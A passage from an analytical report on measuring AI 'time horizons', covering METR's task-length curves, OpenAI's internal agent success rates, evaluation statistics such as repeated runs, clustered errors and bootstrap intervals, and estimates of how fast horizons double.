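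Mixing occupations can also hide a decline, as in the earlier example of programming and music jobs. But when Mertens and colleagues compared tasks within the same occupation, the slope was even flatter, at 0.17, so mixing occupations did not hide a decline here.

Differences in strictness between raters are harder to rule out, because nearly every example had only one rater. Averaging over strict and lenient raters flattens a curve just as averaging over easy and hard tasks does. But when Mertens and colleagues refitted METR's original data with their own equation, they got a slope of 1.08. For differences in strictness alone to flatten that to 0.27, a typical lenient rater would have to accept almost everything and a typical strict one almost nothing. Careless raters do not seem to be responsible either, because ratings from people who passed every attention check gave the same slope as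 ratings from people who failed one.

Errors in the human times are a more serious problem. Mertens and colleagues added random errors to the reported times until the slope fell from 1.08 to 0.27. This required a typical error of a factor of 5.5, which they considered implausible. But their test assumes that the reported times were correct to begin with. If part of the spread in those times is already error, the true times vary less, and smaller errors can flatten the slope as much. By the attenuation formula, a typical error of a factor of about 2.3 would be enough.

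Barry's measurements imply that METR's expert time estimates are typically off by a factor of 2. If the workers' estimates were equally rough, correcting for the error would roughly double the slope, to a little over 0.5. Errors in the workers' time estimates could therefore explain a good part of the flatness, though probably not all of it.

The rest may come from the choice and format of the tasks. GPT-4 first picked the 63% of O*NET tasks on which a language model could save at least 10% of the time. GPT-5 then wrote each example in about 150 words and checked that it contained all the necessary information and needed only a text reply. The systems answered in at most 700 words. If a task takes a person 20 hours, much of that time may go on finding documents, asking colleagues and checking figures, and most of this work disappears once the whole task fits in a paragraph. A rater also can't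 easily tell from a short answer whether 20 hours of work would have led to the same conclusion.

Mertens and colleagues argue that the word limit would hurt long tasks most and so make the curve steeper. They also note that 84% of the answers were under 600 words. These points address the length of the answers but not the missing legwork.

The curve for computing and mathematics was also fairly flat, with a slope of only 0.29. It should have been steep if software were unusual in getting much harder with length. METR's tasks required systems to work with files and run code for long stretches, while these tasks required a single written answer. A company could reasonably use the flat curve for questions that its staff can put in a paragraph, but using it for projects would be risky.

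### Horizons in other fields

In July 2025, METR compared fields using nine existing benchmarks, many of which had only overall scores published for each system. METR therefore ran the reweighting calculation backwards. It assumed a slope of 0.6 per doubling of human time, the average on its own suite, and searched for the horizon at which the curve's average over the benchmark's tasks matched the published score.

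This works well if the assumed slope is right. On METR's own suite, the results were usually within 25% of those from the full method. But an evaluator who had only A's and B's scores on the 100-task test, 76% and 63%, and assumed METR's slope would calculate horizons of about 2.5 hours for A and 1 hour for B, when the true horizon of both is 2 hours.

METR found horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes for software, scientific questions and mathematics contests, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by sight. At the assumed slope, a system that solved half of the software tasks of a given length would solve only 2–4% of the computer-use tasks of that length. Inaccurate mouse clicks accounted for 75% of the failures examined on OSWorld, one of the computer-use benchmarks. One weak skill can therefore make tasks of every length harder in a way that the time humans take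 does not reflect.

These figures describe the systems of early 2025, and METR warned that the result for any single benchmark was noisy. METR estimated that computer use was about two years behind the other fields and improving at a similar rate. If that continued, the horizon for computer use would reach the early-2025 level for software around early 2027.

METR left out benchmarks on which most systems had a slope below 0.25 per doubling, because it judged that a horizon would not be meaningful on those benchmarks. Questions about videos failed this test. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82% correctly for videos under 2 minutes and 67% for videos of 30 to 60 minutes, which would imply a horizon of more than 1,000 minutes. METR suspected that a question about a long video needs no more steps than one about a short video. Mertens and colleagues' tasks would also fail the test, since their slope is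 only 0.08 per doubling.

### Research tasks inside OpenAI

Newer evidence comes from work that people actually handed to AI systems. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, estimates how often coding agents complete research tasks for the company's staff. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives these rates of success without human intervention:

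| Estimated human effort | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Here, success clearly falls with task length. Between the two bands, October's log-odds of success fall by 0.46 for one doubling in length, or about 1.5 for a tenfold increase. This slope is far steeper than in Mertens and colleagues' survey and close to the slopes on METR's suite. Two points give only a rough slope, but it suggests that the shape of METR's curve applies to this work better than its position does.

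Success again depends heavily on the kind of work. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded unaided on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but on only 25% of tasks that involved writing code for running and serving models. At the rate success fell with task length in October, a task would have to be about 39 times longer to produce the same drop. The kinds of work at OpenAI may also differ in typical length, so length could explain part of the gap.

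If a person steps in, the task does not count as an unaided success, even if the agent did most of the work. In OpenAI's previous report, from September, more than half of the successful tasks of 4 to 8 hours needed human intervention, according to The Rundown AI. If that was still true in October, when 35% succeeded unaided, more than 70% succeeded with or without help. The September charts also left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, which could make the rates too high or too low.

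OpenAI cautions that its researchers may have changed what they assign to agents, so the rise since March does not measure capability alone. The figures understate the improvement if researchers assign harder tasks as they come to trust the agents, and overstate it if researchers learn which tasks the agents do well and assign them more of those.

### Naam's comparison

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) argues that horizons from benchmarks far exceed what systems manage in real work. He compares the 80% horizons suggested by METR's trend with those he derives from internal data at OpenAI and Google. For the same systems, the benchmark horizons are 33 times as long as those from OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as those from Google's. For the best systems of 1 September, the benchmark horizon is 26.7 hours, 133 times the horizon of about 12 minutes from OpenAI's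 data.

The 26.7 hours is an estimate, made by converting scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index into METR horizons, which do not always rise in step with the index. METR's November update provides a more direct figure. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, credits The Information with the finding that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week. If this means a 50% horizon of 40 hours, and the 80% horizon is a tenth as long, as it was for Claude Opus 4.6, then the 80% horizon is 4 hours. That is 20 times OpenAI's 12 minutes, compared with 133 times using the 26.7-hour estimate.

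Naam's 12-minute figure is also uncertain. A logistic curve through OpenAI's two bands for October gives an 80% horizon of 16 minutes, which is close to that figure but far below the 2-to-8-hour range of the data. The same curve gives a 50% horizon of 2.2 hours, just inside that range.

The choice of success level also affects how fast progress looks. Naam reports that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts predicted. On curves drawn through the two bands, the 80% horizon rose from 13 minutes in March to 16 minutes in October, while the 50% horizon rose from 51 minutes to 2.2 hours. The success rate on the 2-to-4-hour tasks doubled over the same period.

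High success levels are also hard to reach in real work because some tasks are impossible, for instance when the system can't access the data. If one task in ten at every length were impossible, system A's 80% horizon would fall from 32 minutes to 17. If one in five were impossible, A would have no 80% horizon, however good it was at the rest.

Even with these corrections, METR's curve overestimates the success rate on OpenAI's tasks by about 40 percentage points. A system with a 40-hour horizon and a slope of 0.6 should complete about 83% of the tasks in OpenAI's shorter band and 76% in the longer one, but OpenAI observed 46% and 35%.

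The explanation may be that METR and OpenAI count different people's hours. Kwa and colleagues timed outsiders, who took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers to fix METR's own software. OpenAI's researchers know their own code. If OpenAI's estimates are insiders' times, a task in the shorter band could be a 14-hour or even a 51-hour task by METR's standard. The curve would then predict 65% success at 14 hours or 46% at 51 hours, instead of 83%.

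The second figure matches OpenAI's result exactly, but only by luck, because the inputs are rough. It is also unclear whose effort OpenAI estimated or how many of its researchers were using GPT-6 Astra. Still, the calculation shows that a difference in timing could account for most of the gap without the systems being any worse at real work. Naam is right that a manager can't expect a 40-hour benchmark horizon to hold for 40 hours of an employee's work, but his ratios do not show how much of the difference is due to the systems and how much to the timing.

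### Work that needs judgement

For some work, correcting for length or familiarity would probably not be enough. In METR's November update, Kinniment and colleagues included tasks without automatic scoring, such as designing evaluations and scoring philosophical arguments. No system produced anything useful when designing evaluations, and Newsroom America reports that the systems scored philosophical arguments worse than people did. If the time a task takes people were all that mattered, systems that can finish a week's programming should have had some success at designing an evaluation.

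The complete failure at designing evaluations needs a human comparison, because researchers also discard many of their colleagues' ideas. A result of zero means more if people working under the same conditions usually produce something useful. The scoring task includes such a comparison, so it is better evidence of a gap.

One explanation is that AI systems get more training on work that a program can check. Epoch AI warns that the recent acceleration it measured is concentrated in programming and mathematics, and that progress on work that is harder to check may not have sped up in the same way.

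OpenAI's internal results do not fit neatly with this explanation. Agents did well at watching a training run for problems, which sounds like it takes judgement, but badly at writing serving code, which is programming. Evaluators would need success rates by both task length and kind of work to tell whether judgement is what makes a task hard.

### Correcting the curve with local tasks

A team can avoid much of this uncertainty by testing the system on a sample of its own work. The team in the first example expects A to complete 47% of its tasks. Suppose the team draws 40 tasks at random from its records, keeping the same proportions of short and long ones, and A completes 11 of them, or 28%.

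The team can keep the published curve's slope and find the shift in log-odds that makes the predicted average equal 28%. Here that shift is −1, the same as the one used earlier. The corrected success rates are 43% on 1-hour tasks, 15% on 4-hour tasks and 8% on 8-hour tasks. Estimating only the shift takes far fewer tasks than fitting a new curve, which would also require estimating a slope.

The correction assumes that the team's tasks are harder by the same amount at every length. The team can check this by comparing predictions with results for short and long tasks separately. If A did as well as predicted on the 1-hour tasks and failed all the others, the slope would need to change too. Each kind of work also needs its own shift. At OpenAI, a single shift would have made the agents look too weak at monitoring and too strong at serving code.

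The random draw matters because people tend to test a system on tasks they already expect it to do well or badly. The human times for the sample and for the rest of the workload should also come from the same kind of person. The shift then accounts for any constant ratio between the team's hours and METR's, so the team does not need to know how much faster its staff are than METR's participants.

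The correction goes out of date as people change what they delegate. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) studied the use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, in *The Shift to Agentic AI*. In the first half of 2026, the share of individual users who gave it at least one task that would take a person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold. A change in the kind of work can matter as much as a change in its length. If monitoring fell from 30% of a team's requests to 10%, and the rest were serving code, OpenAI's success rates imply that overall success would fall from 41% to 30% even if the agents stayed the same.

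## How many tasks and runs are needed

The team in the last example tested system A on 40 of the team's own tasks, and it succeeded on 11, or 28%. With a sample this small, the 95% confidence interval for A's success rate on all of the team's work runs from about 16% to 43%. The published curve's prediction of 47% is just outside this interval, so the team has good reason to correct the curve but knows only roughly by how much. Testing more tasks would narrow the interval, but repeating the same 40 might barely change it.

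### Tasks and runs

Chance affects a test score at three levels: which families of tasks the test includes, which tasks it includes from each family, and how each run goes. The simplest case to start with is a set of unrelated tasks with one run each.

The variance of a single pass-or-fail result is p(1 − p), where p is the success probability. In the worked example, system A's variances over the 100 tasks add up to 70 × 0.09 + 25 × 0.25 + 5 × 0.09 = 13. The standard error of A's average is √13 / 100, or 3.6 percentage points, so a 95% interval extends about 7 points either side of 76%. Halving the standard error would take 400 tasks.

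The 3.6 points would be the same whether A had an even chance on every 2-hour task or always solved half of them and always failed the rest. The difference matters once the evaluator repeats the runs. With k runs at each of n tasks:

variance of the average = (variance between tasks + variance within tasks / k) / n

The variance between tasks is the variance of their success probabilities, p, and the variance within tasks is the average of p(1 − p). More tasks reduce the contribution of both to the variance of the average score, but more runs per task reduce only the contribution of the second. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) works through a case in which the success probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1. Compared with one run per task, two runs cut the variance of the average score by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds.

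The next table shows the standard error, in percentage points, for 25 tasks with an average success rate of 50%. The last column is close to what METR saw when GPT-5 attempted tasks near its horizon.

| Runs per task | Even chance on every task | Chances spread evenly from 0 to 1 | A third certain, a third hopeless, a third even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 2 | 7.1 | 8.2 | 9.1 |
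| 4 | 5.0 | 7.1 | 8.7 |
| 8 | 3.5 | 6.5 | 8.4 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 5.8 | 8.2 |

Running 50 such tasks once each would give a standard error of 7.1 points in every column. In the last column, that is lower than the standard error from 25 tasks, no matter how many times each is run.

### How much repeated runs agree

Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% of sets of repeated runs in METR's data had the same outcome in every run, against about 60% expected if the runs were independent. The expected figure is high because most tasks are either very easy or very hard for any one system. Six independent runs that each have a 99% chance of success all agree 94% of the time, while six with an even chance all agree only 3% of the time. The gap between 60% and 83% shows that runs all agree on many tasks where the curve predicts mixed results. Nguyen and Fithian's fullest model includes correlation between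 runs, which keeps a task with many runs from counting for too much.

The correlation determines how many independent runs the repeats are worth:

effective number of runs = k / (1 + (k − 1) × correlation)

*ClawsBench* (2026), a test of AI office assistants in simulated workspaces, measured a correlation of 0.48 between runs of the same task in a pilot. At that level, eight runs of one task give about as much information as 1.8 runs of different tasks, and no number of repeats gives as much as 2.1. The last column of the table uses a correlation of two thirds, which lowers the limit to 1.5.

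Random variation between runs can still be large enough to matter. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 runs on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. A system's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on the run. The standard deviation exceeded 1.5 points even at temperature 0, the setting meant to remove randomness from a model's output. Over 500 tasks, a standard deviation of 1.5 points implies an average variance of about 0.11 between runs of the same task. The total variance of a pass-or-fail result cannot exceed 0.25, so differences between runs accounted for at least 45% of it.

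*Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) reports that detecting an improvement on this test takes about 9 runs per task for a gain of 2 points and 36 for a gain of 1 point. Both figures account only for variation between runs, which has a standard deviation of 1.5 points, so they apply to someone who cares only about those 500 tasks. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) gives a driving theory test with published questions and a list of important unsolved problems as examples where only a fixed set of tasks matters. Most evaluators want to know about other tasks too, so they also have to account for the variance between tasks.

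Lowering the temperature is no substitute for more tasks. In Miller's example, a system answers true-or-false questions, and its chances of being right are spread evenly from 0 to 1. If it always gave its more likely answer, every chance above a half would become 1 and the rest would become 0. The variance within tasks would disappear, but that between tasks would triple, from 1/12 to 1/4. A single run would be no more precise than before, and repeating it would no longer improve the estimate.

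Repeated runs make sense mainly because tasks are expensive to build. For a fixed budget, the best number of runs per task is:

k = √(cost of a task / cost of a run × variance within tasks / variance between tasks)

The best number of runs per task is about 7 if building and timing a task costs 100 times as much as running it once and the variances are those in the last column of the table. This is close to METR's practice, which is usually six to eight runs. An evaluator who already has the tasks should run all of them once before running any twice.

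### Families of similar tasks

A system that solves one task in a family will often solve the others, so families reduce the value of extra tasks just as tasks reduce the value of extra runs. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, a technique from the social sciences. The evaluator subtracts the overall average from each task's score, adds up these differences within each family, and squares each family's total:

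clustered standard error = √(sum of the squared family totals) / n

If tasks in a family are unrelated, their differences tend to cancel before squaring, but the differences add up if the system does well on all the tasks or badly on all of them.

Suppose the 25 two-hour tasks in the worked example come from five families of five, and A solves 5, 4, 3, 1 and 0 of them, or 52% overall. The average family has 2.6 successes, and the five families differ from that average by 2.4, 1.4, 0.4, −1.6 and −2.6. The squares of these differences add up to 17.2, so the clustered standard error is √17.2 / 25, or 16.6 percentage points. Treating the tasks as independent would give 10 points. The 25 tasks therefore estimate A's success rate about as precisely as nine independent tasks would.

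Miller measured the effect on real tests. DROP has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and its clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one, so the questions give about as much precision as 1,000 unrelated ones. On RACE-H, which has 3,498 questions about 1,045 passages, the clustered error was only 10% larger than the ordinary one. MGSM has 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages. Its clustered error was 1.9 times the ordinary one, so its 2,500 questions are equivalent to about 700 unrelated ones. This is more than 250 because a system may solve a problem in one language and fail it in another.

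### The hierarchical bootstrap

These formulas are for averages. A horizon comes from a fitted curve, so METR estimates its uncertainty with a hierarchical bootstrap, which imitates drawing a new test by resampling the existing one:

1. Draw 79 families at random from the suite's 79, putting each one back after drawing it. On average, 29 families are missing from the new set and others appear more than once.
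2. From each family drawn, draw as many tasks as it contains, again putting each one back.
3. From each task drawn, draw as many runs as the system made, in the same way.
4. Recalculate the family weights, fit the curve and record the horizon.
5. Repeat many times. The middle 95% of the recorded horizons is the confidence interval.

*ClawsBench* uses a simpler version, which averages the runs for each task and then resamples only the tasks, 10,000 times. This already accounts for chance in the runs, because lucky and unlucky runs affect the task averages. Resampling the runs as well counts some of that chance twice. Similarly, resampling both families and the tasks within them counts some of the variation between tasks twice. The effect is usually small. If success varied as much within families as between them, and every family had three tasks, resampling both layers would make the interval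 about 8% wider than resampling families alone.

With few families, bootstrap intervals are instead too narrow. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents on multi-stage analysis, has only 15 cases. In a simulation based on its results, the 95% bootstrap interval contained the true value 92% of the time with 15 cases and 91% with 12. An interval based on the t distribution, which allows for small samples, contained it 93% to 95% of the time. METR's 79 families are enough to avoid most of this problem for the suite as a whole, but only a few contain tasks near the horizons of the strongest systems.

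### Intervals for small samples

A has a 59% chance of failing all five 16-hour tasks if it attempts each once. The usual formula would then give a standard error of zero, as if the evaluator were certain that A could never do such tasks. The bootstrap would also give zero, because resampling five failures produces only failures.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, argue that evaluators should not use the usual formula with fewer than a few hundred tasks. They simulated 80,000 small tests with known success rates. Even with 100 tasks, the usual 95% interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, and the bootstrap did no better. They recommend using a Wilson interval or a Bayesian interval instead. The Wilson interval, also used for the team's 40 tasks, contains every success rate reasonably compatible with the result. For no successes in five tasks, it runs from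 0 to 43%. A Bayesian interval that treats all success rates as equally likely beforehand runs from 0.4% to 46% for the same result.

For tests with families, Bowyer and colleagues found that clustered standard errors were also too small. Only a Bayesian model that included the families gave reliable intervals. This model had an advantage because the simulated data came from the distributions it assumed, but when Bowyer and colleagues varied the assumptions, its intervals generally did at least as well as the usual ones. Miller considers the usual formula adequate for large tests, so the two recommendations mostly apply to tests of different sizes.

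### The effective number of tasks

Unequal weights can turn a large test into a small one. If w is a task's weight, and the system attempts every task once:

variance of the weighted average = sum of w²p(1 − p) / (sum of w)²

If tasks in the worked example are weighted by pay, a 15-minute task counts for $10, a 2-hour task for $120 and a 16-hour task for $1,600. A's weighted score is 25%, with a standard error of 9.5 points, compared with 3.6 points for the unweighted average. The five long tasks account for 93% of the weighted score's variance.

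Each success on a long task adds 14 points to the score, so A almost never scores close to its true 25%. If A's results on the other tasks are typical, it scores about 18% when it solves none of the long tasks (59% of the time) and about 32% when it solves one (33% of the time).

The effective sample size shows how serious the problem is before anyone runs a system:

effective number of tasks = (sum of w)² / sum of w²

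This is 100 with equal weights, about 16 with hours as weights, and about 10 with pay as weights. The formula assumes that results are equally variable on every task. A's standard error would then be 11.2 points, but it is a little lower because A fails the long tasks fairly consistently.

Adding more 15-minute tasks would barely reduce the standard error of the pay-weighted score. Adding fifteen 16-hour tasks, without changing the share of pay that such tasks represent, would reduce it from 9.5 points to 5.3. With 100 tasks, the best split is 5 short, 37 medium and 58 long, which would reduce it to 3.5 points. But timing one person on each task would then take about 1,000 hours instead of 148.

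### Horizons near the top of the range

A horizon can be much less certain than an average from the same test. With one run on each of the 100 tasks, a standard large-sample calculation gives A's 2-hour horizon a 95% interval from about 1 hour to 3.9 hours. B's interval is wider, from 27 minutes to 9 hours, because its curve is flatter.

A test needs many tasks near the system's horizon. In December 2025, a critic of METR's chart pointed out that the leading systems of that year had horizons between one and four hours, a range in which the original suite had only 14 tasks. One or two extra successes could therefore noticeably raise a system's estimated horizon. Developers could also see from the published task descriptions which skills to train.

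The curve uses results from tasks of every length, so it is an exaggeration to say that 14 tasks determined the estimates. But the critic was right about the precision. At a 50% success rate, 14 unrelated tasks give a standard error of 13 percentage points. On a curve with GPT-5's slope of 0.8, success near the horizon falls by about 14 points when the time a human needs doubles. One standard error on those tasks therefore corresponds to almost a doubling of the horizon.

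The problem is worse at the end of the range, where there are no results from even longer tasks to constrain the curve. In the worked example, if A performs as expected on the shorter tasks, its estimated horizon is 1.8 hours with none of the five 16-hour tasks solved, about 2.3 hours with one solved and 3 hours with two.

METR's first interval for Claude Opus 4.5, from 1.8 to 20.4 hours, is lopsided for the same reason. The estimate was 4.8 hours, which is 2.7 times the lower end, but the upper end is 4.2 times the estimate. Some resamples omit several of the long tasks that the system failed, and in those the fitted curve can stay above 50% even for very long tasks. METR's Thomas Kwa wrote of having no idea whether the true horizon was 3.5 hours or 6.5.

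METR estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. Only five of the suite's 228 tasks were 16 hours or longer. More runs of those five tasks would have measured Mythos's performance on them more precisely, but would not have shown whether they were typical of day-long work. METR needed more long tasks, which its newer suite includes.

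### Changing the suite

The next table shows how much horizons changed when METR changed its task suite in January 2026. The horizons are in minutes, with 95% intervals, as METR published them before it corrected the regularization mistake.

| System | Old suite (170 tasks) | New suite (228 tasks) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 (2.5 to 10.3) | 3.5 (1.6 to 6.9) | −35% |
| GPT-4 Turbo (November 2023) | 8.5 (4.0 to 16.1) | 3.6 (1.6 to 7.5) | −57% |
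| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (28 to 94) | 60 (32 to 106) | +7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 (44 to 144) | 101 (58 to 170) | +18% |
| o3 | 94 (48 to 165) | 121 (74 to 201) | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68 to 281) | 214 (117 to 480) | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110 to 1,268) | 320 (170 to 729) | +11% |

The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, and the upper end of Claude Opus 4.5's interval fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. Most of the new estimates were inside the old intervals, but this is a lenient test because the intervals allow for an entirely new set of tasks. Of the 228 tasks, 155 came from the old suite, 102 of them unchanged. A shift of 55% is therefore more surprising than it would be if all the tasks were new.

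METR also changed the software that runs the tests, and repeated the old tasks with the new software to measure the effect. The horizon rose by 34% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 5% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and fell by 7% for Claude Opus 4.5, 17% for o3 and 35% for GPT-4o. The drop in average success was statistically significant for GPT-4o and o3, so the software probably made some difference. The other changes could be due to chance in the runs. The largest changes, of about a third, are large for a repeat of the same tasks, although the intervals for these systems are even wider.

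Removing tasks can change an estimate as much as adding them. METR reports that dropping the 34 public tasks from the set of 228 changes most systems' 50% horizons by 5–10%. The exception is Claude Opus 4.6, whose horizon fell by 40%, to about 7 hours, mainly because the RE-Bench problems were removed.

A gap between results on public and private tasks can be a sign that a system has seen the answers. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and there was no sign in simple checks that the system had memorised the RE-Bench ones. Opus 4.6 is also good at other tasks that, like those in RE-Bench, involve improving a program's performance. Barry concluded that the drop probably just shows how much a few tasks can affect a horizon. The lower figure is within the system's interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

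### Very high reliability

METR estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 tasks in each band of task lengths, which matches a simple calculation. A system that succeeds 99% of the time has a 5% chance of completing 300 unrelated tasks without a failure (0.99³⁰⁰ = 0.05). A perfect score on 300 tasks is therefore just enough to rule out a failure rate above 1% with 95% confidence. At the same confidence, a perfect score on 20 tasks rules out only failure rates above 14%.

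Even 300 tasks allow only a rough measurement. On average, a system with a true success rate of 99% would fail three of them and one at 98% would fail six, but chance could easily make the better system fail more. Measuring a 99% success rate to within half a percentage point would take about 1,500 tasks.

The tasks also have to be very different. If the 300 consisted of 100 groups of three near-copies, a perfect score would rule out only failure rates above 3%. Rare failures often come from unusual situations, and a test that omits those situations will miss the failures however many runs it includes. Dividing METR's range of one second to 30 hours into bands that each span a factor of four would give eight or nine bands. At 300 tasks each, they would need around 2,500 tasks, more than ten times as many as the suite contained.

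Nearly all of these tasks would have to be free of faults. If scoring errors made 1% of them impossible, a system would fail three of the 300 tasks in each band because of those errors, as many as a system with a 99% success rate would fail if no tasks were faulty. The same three tasks would hardly affect an estimate of the 80% horizon, where a system fails about 60 tasks in 300. When METR revised its original suite, it removed or redefined almost a third of the tasks, mostly because of faults.

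## Comparing systems and measuring progress over time

A test that is too small to measure a system's horizon to within a factor of two can still show which of two systems is better. Both systems face the same tasks, so a test that happens to contain unusually hard ones lowers both scores, and the difference between them changes much less than either score.

### Two systems on the same tasks

Suppose two new invented systems, F and G, make four runs at each of eight unrelated tasks.

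| Task | F: success | G: success | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| 2 | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| 3 | 75% | 100% | 25 |
| 4 | 50% | 75% | 25 |
| 5 | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 6 | 25% | 50% | 25 |
| 7 | 0% | 25% | 25 |
| 8 | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Average | 50% | 62.5% | 12.5 |

The standard error is 14.2 percentage points for F's average and 13.4 for G's. If the averages came from two separate tests, the standard error of the difference would be √(14.2² + 13.4²), or 19.5 points, and a gap of 12.5 points would be almost no evidence that the systems differ.

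A paired calculation uses only the eight differences in the last column. Their standard deviation is 13.4 points, so the standard error of their average is 13.4 / √8, or 4.7 points. The 95% interval, based on the t distribution, runs from about 1 to 24 points, so G is probably better. Two separate tests would each need about 17 times as many tasks to be this precise.

The gain comes from the last term of this formula:

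variance of the difference = variance of F + variance of G − 2 × covariance

The same tasks are hard for F and G, and their results have a correlation of 0.94. Pairing helps less when the systems are less similar. With a correlation of 0.5, pairing would reduce the standard error only from 19.5 points to 13.8.

METR's published intervals don't reflect this gain. METR (2026) fits each system's curve and resamples its results separately, so two systems' intervals can overlap heavily even if one is reliably better. An evaluator can instead fit both systems' curves to the same resampled test each time and record the ratio of their horizons.

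Pairing scores by task can reveal a difference between two sets of results even when their intervals overlap. The intervals for o3's horizon before METR changed its testing software (49 to 171 minutes) and after (39 to 150 minutes) overlap almost completely, but METR found a significant difference when it compared o3's scores task by task.

### When shared errors do not cancel

Comparisons of horizons also depend on the slopes. If every task is harder than expected from its human time, by an amount d in log-odds, each system's horizon is multiplied by e^(−d/slope). If two systems have the same slope, the ratio between their horizons stays the same. Systems A and B have different slopes, so in the earlier workplace example a shift of 1 cut A's horizon from 2 hours to 47 minutes and B's from 2 hours to 10 minutes. A's horizon would then appear almost five times as long as B's, although the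 two started equal.

Errors also don't cancel out if they affect tasks that matter for only one of the systems. Mistakes about how long the longest tasks take humans mostly affect the strongest system, because weaker ones fail those tasks regardless of the time assigned to them. Leaving out METR's public tasks, for instance, shrank Claude Opus 4.6's lead over most other systems by at least a third. Cotra, who works at METR, wrote in March 2026 that it was very hard to tell levels of capability apart in that range.

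### Fitting a doubling time

To measure progress, METR takes the systems that were the best available when they came out and fits a straight line to the logarithms of their horizons:

log₂ of the horizon = a + b × release date

If dates are in months, b is the number of doublings per month and the doubling time is 1/b months. The line minimizes the sum of squared errors.

The next table covers three hypothetical systems released six months apart. The first row gives their measured horizons, and the other rows show what the horizons would be if the human times were wrong in various ways.

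| | Month 0 | Month 6 | Month 12 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As measured | 30 minutes | 1 hour | 4 hours | 4 months |
| All human times twice too long | 15 minutes | 30 minutes | 2 hours | 4 months |
| Only the newest horizon twice too long | 30 minutes | 1 hour | 2 hours | 6 months |
| Only the newest horizon half as long as it should be | 30 minutes | 1 hour | 8 hours | 3 months |

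The base-2 logarithms of the measured horizons, in hours, are −1, 0 and 2, and the best-fit line through them rises by 0.25 a month. Halving every horizon subtracts 1 from each logarithm, which lowers the line but leaves its slope unchanged. The slope does change if only the newest horizon is wrong, which is a weakness of the method because the first and last points affect the slope most and the newest systems usually have the least certain horizons.

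An error that changes all horizons by the same factor still shifts the date at which the trend reaches a given level. A tenfold error is 3.3 doublings, which shifts the date by about 23 months if the horizon doubles every 7 months and by about 12 months if it doubles every 3.6 months.

### Testing the doubling time

ErnestScribbler's reanalysis of 29 November 2026 allowed for errors in the human times and for failed attempts. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant, even where the horizons changed by a factor of 2.3.

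Counting failed attempts raised horizons by 28–47%. Even if the oldest system's horizon rose by 28% and the newest one's by 47%, the ratio between them would grow by only 15%, or a fifth of a doubling. Horizons on METR's 228-task suite doubled 6.5 times from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5, so an extra fifth of a doubling would change the pace by about 3%.

The only bias that ErnestScribbler could not test is that stronger people may have been timed on the harder tasks. This would make the newest systems' horizons too short relative to the older ones, so progress would look slower than it is. If the people timed on the longest tasks were twice as fast as those timed on the shortest, the 6.5 doublings should have been about 7.5, and the true doubling time would be about 13% shorter than the measured one.

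### From seven months to less than four

METR's original study found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Later estimates are shorter, partly because they cover more recent systems and partly because METR changed the tasks. METR published enough figures with Time Horizon 1.1 to separate the two causes:

| Systems released | Old suite (170 tasks) | New suite (228 tasks) |
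|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days (162 to 223) | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129 to 211) | 131 days (107 to 161) |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The choice of period affects the doubling time more than the choice of task suite. On the old tasks alone, the doubling time falls from 196 days to 109 when the trend line starts in 2024 instead of 2019. Switching to the new tasks shortens it by 20 to 34 days in the two later periods, because the new suite lowered GPT-4's horizon and raised those of recent systems. In the top row, the new figure still uses old measurements for the systems before GPT-4, which METR did not retest.

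These differences compound to a large gap, since doubling times of 196, 131 and 89 days mean that horizons grow by factors of 3.6, 6.9 and 17 a year. In January 2026, when the best measured horizon was about five hours, Cotra had to choose between such rates to forecast the best horizon at the end of the year. Extrapolated from Opus 4.5's release in November 2025, the three rates give about 20, 40 and 115 hours by then. Cotra's median forecast was 24 hours, with an 80th percentile of about 40. By March, after METR estimated a horizon of 12 hours for Opus 4.6, Cotra considered the forecasts for software much too conservative.

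METR's update of 20 November 2026, by Kinniment and colleagues, supports the faster rates. It uses a new suite whose tasks would take people far longer than those in the old one. Faisal, citing The Information, reports a doubling time of roughly 3.6 months and a horizon of about a work week for the best systems, including GPT-6 Astra. If a work week means 40 hours, the best horizon reached Cotra's 80th percentile with more than a month of the year left.

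A doubling time of 3.6 months is about 110 days, or tenfold growth a year. That is shorter than the 131 days METR had found since 2023 but longer than the 89 days since 2024, so it does not by itself show that progress sped up again in 2026. But it does count against a predicted slowdown. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary written after the January update, said growth would probably slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) took up a sizable share of developers' computing budgets.

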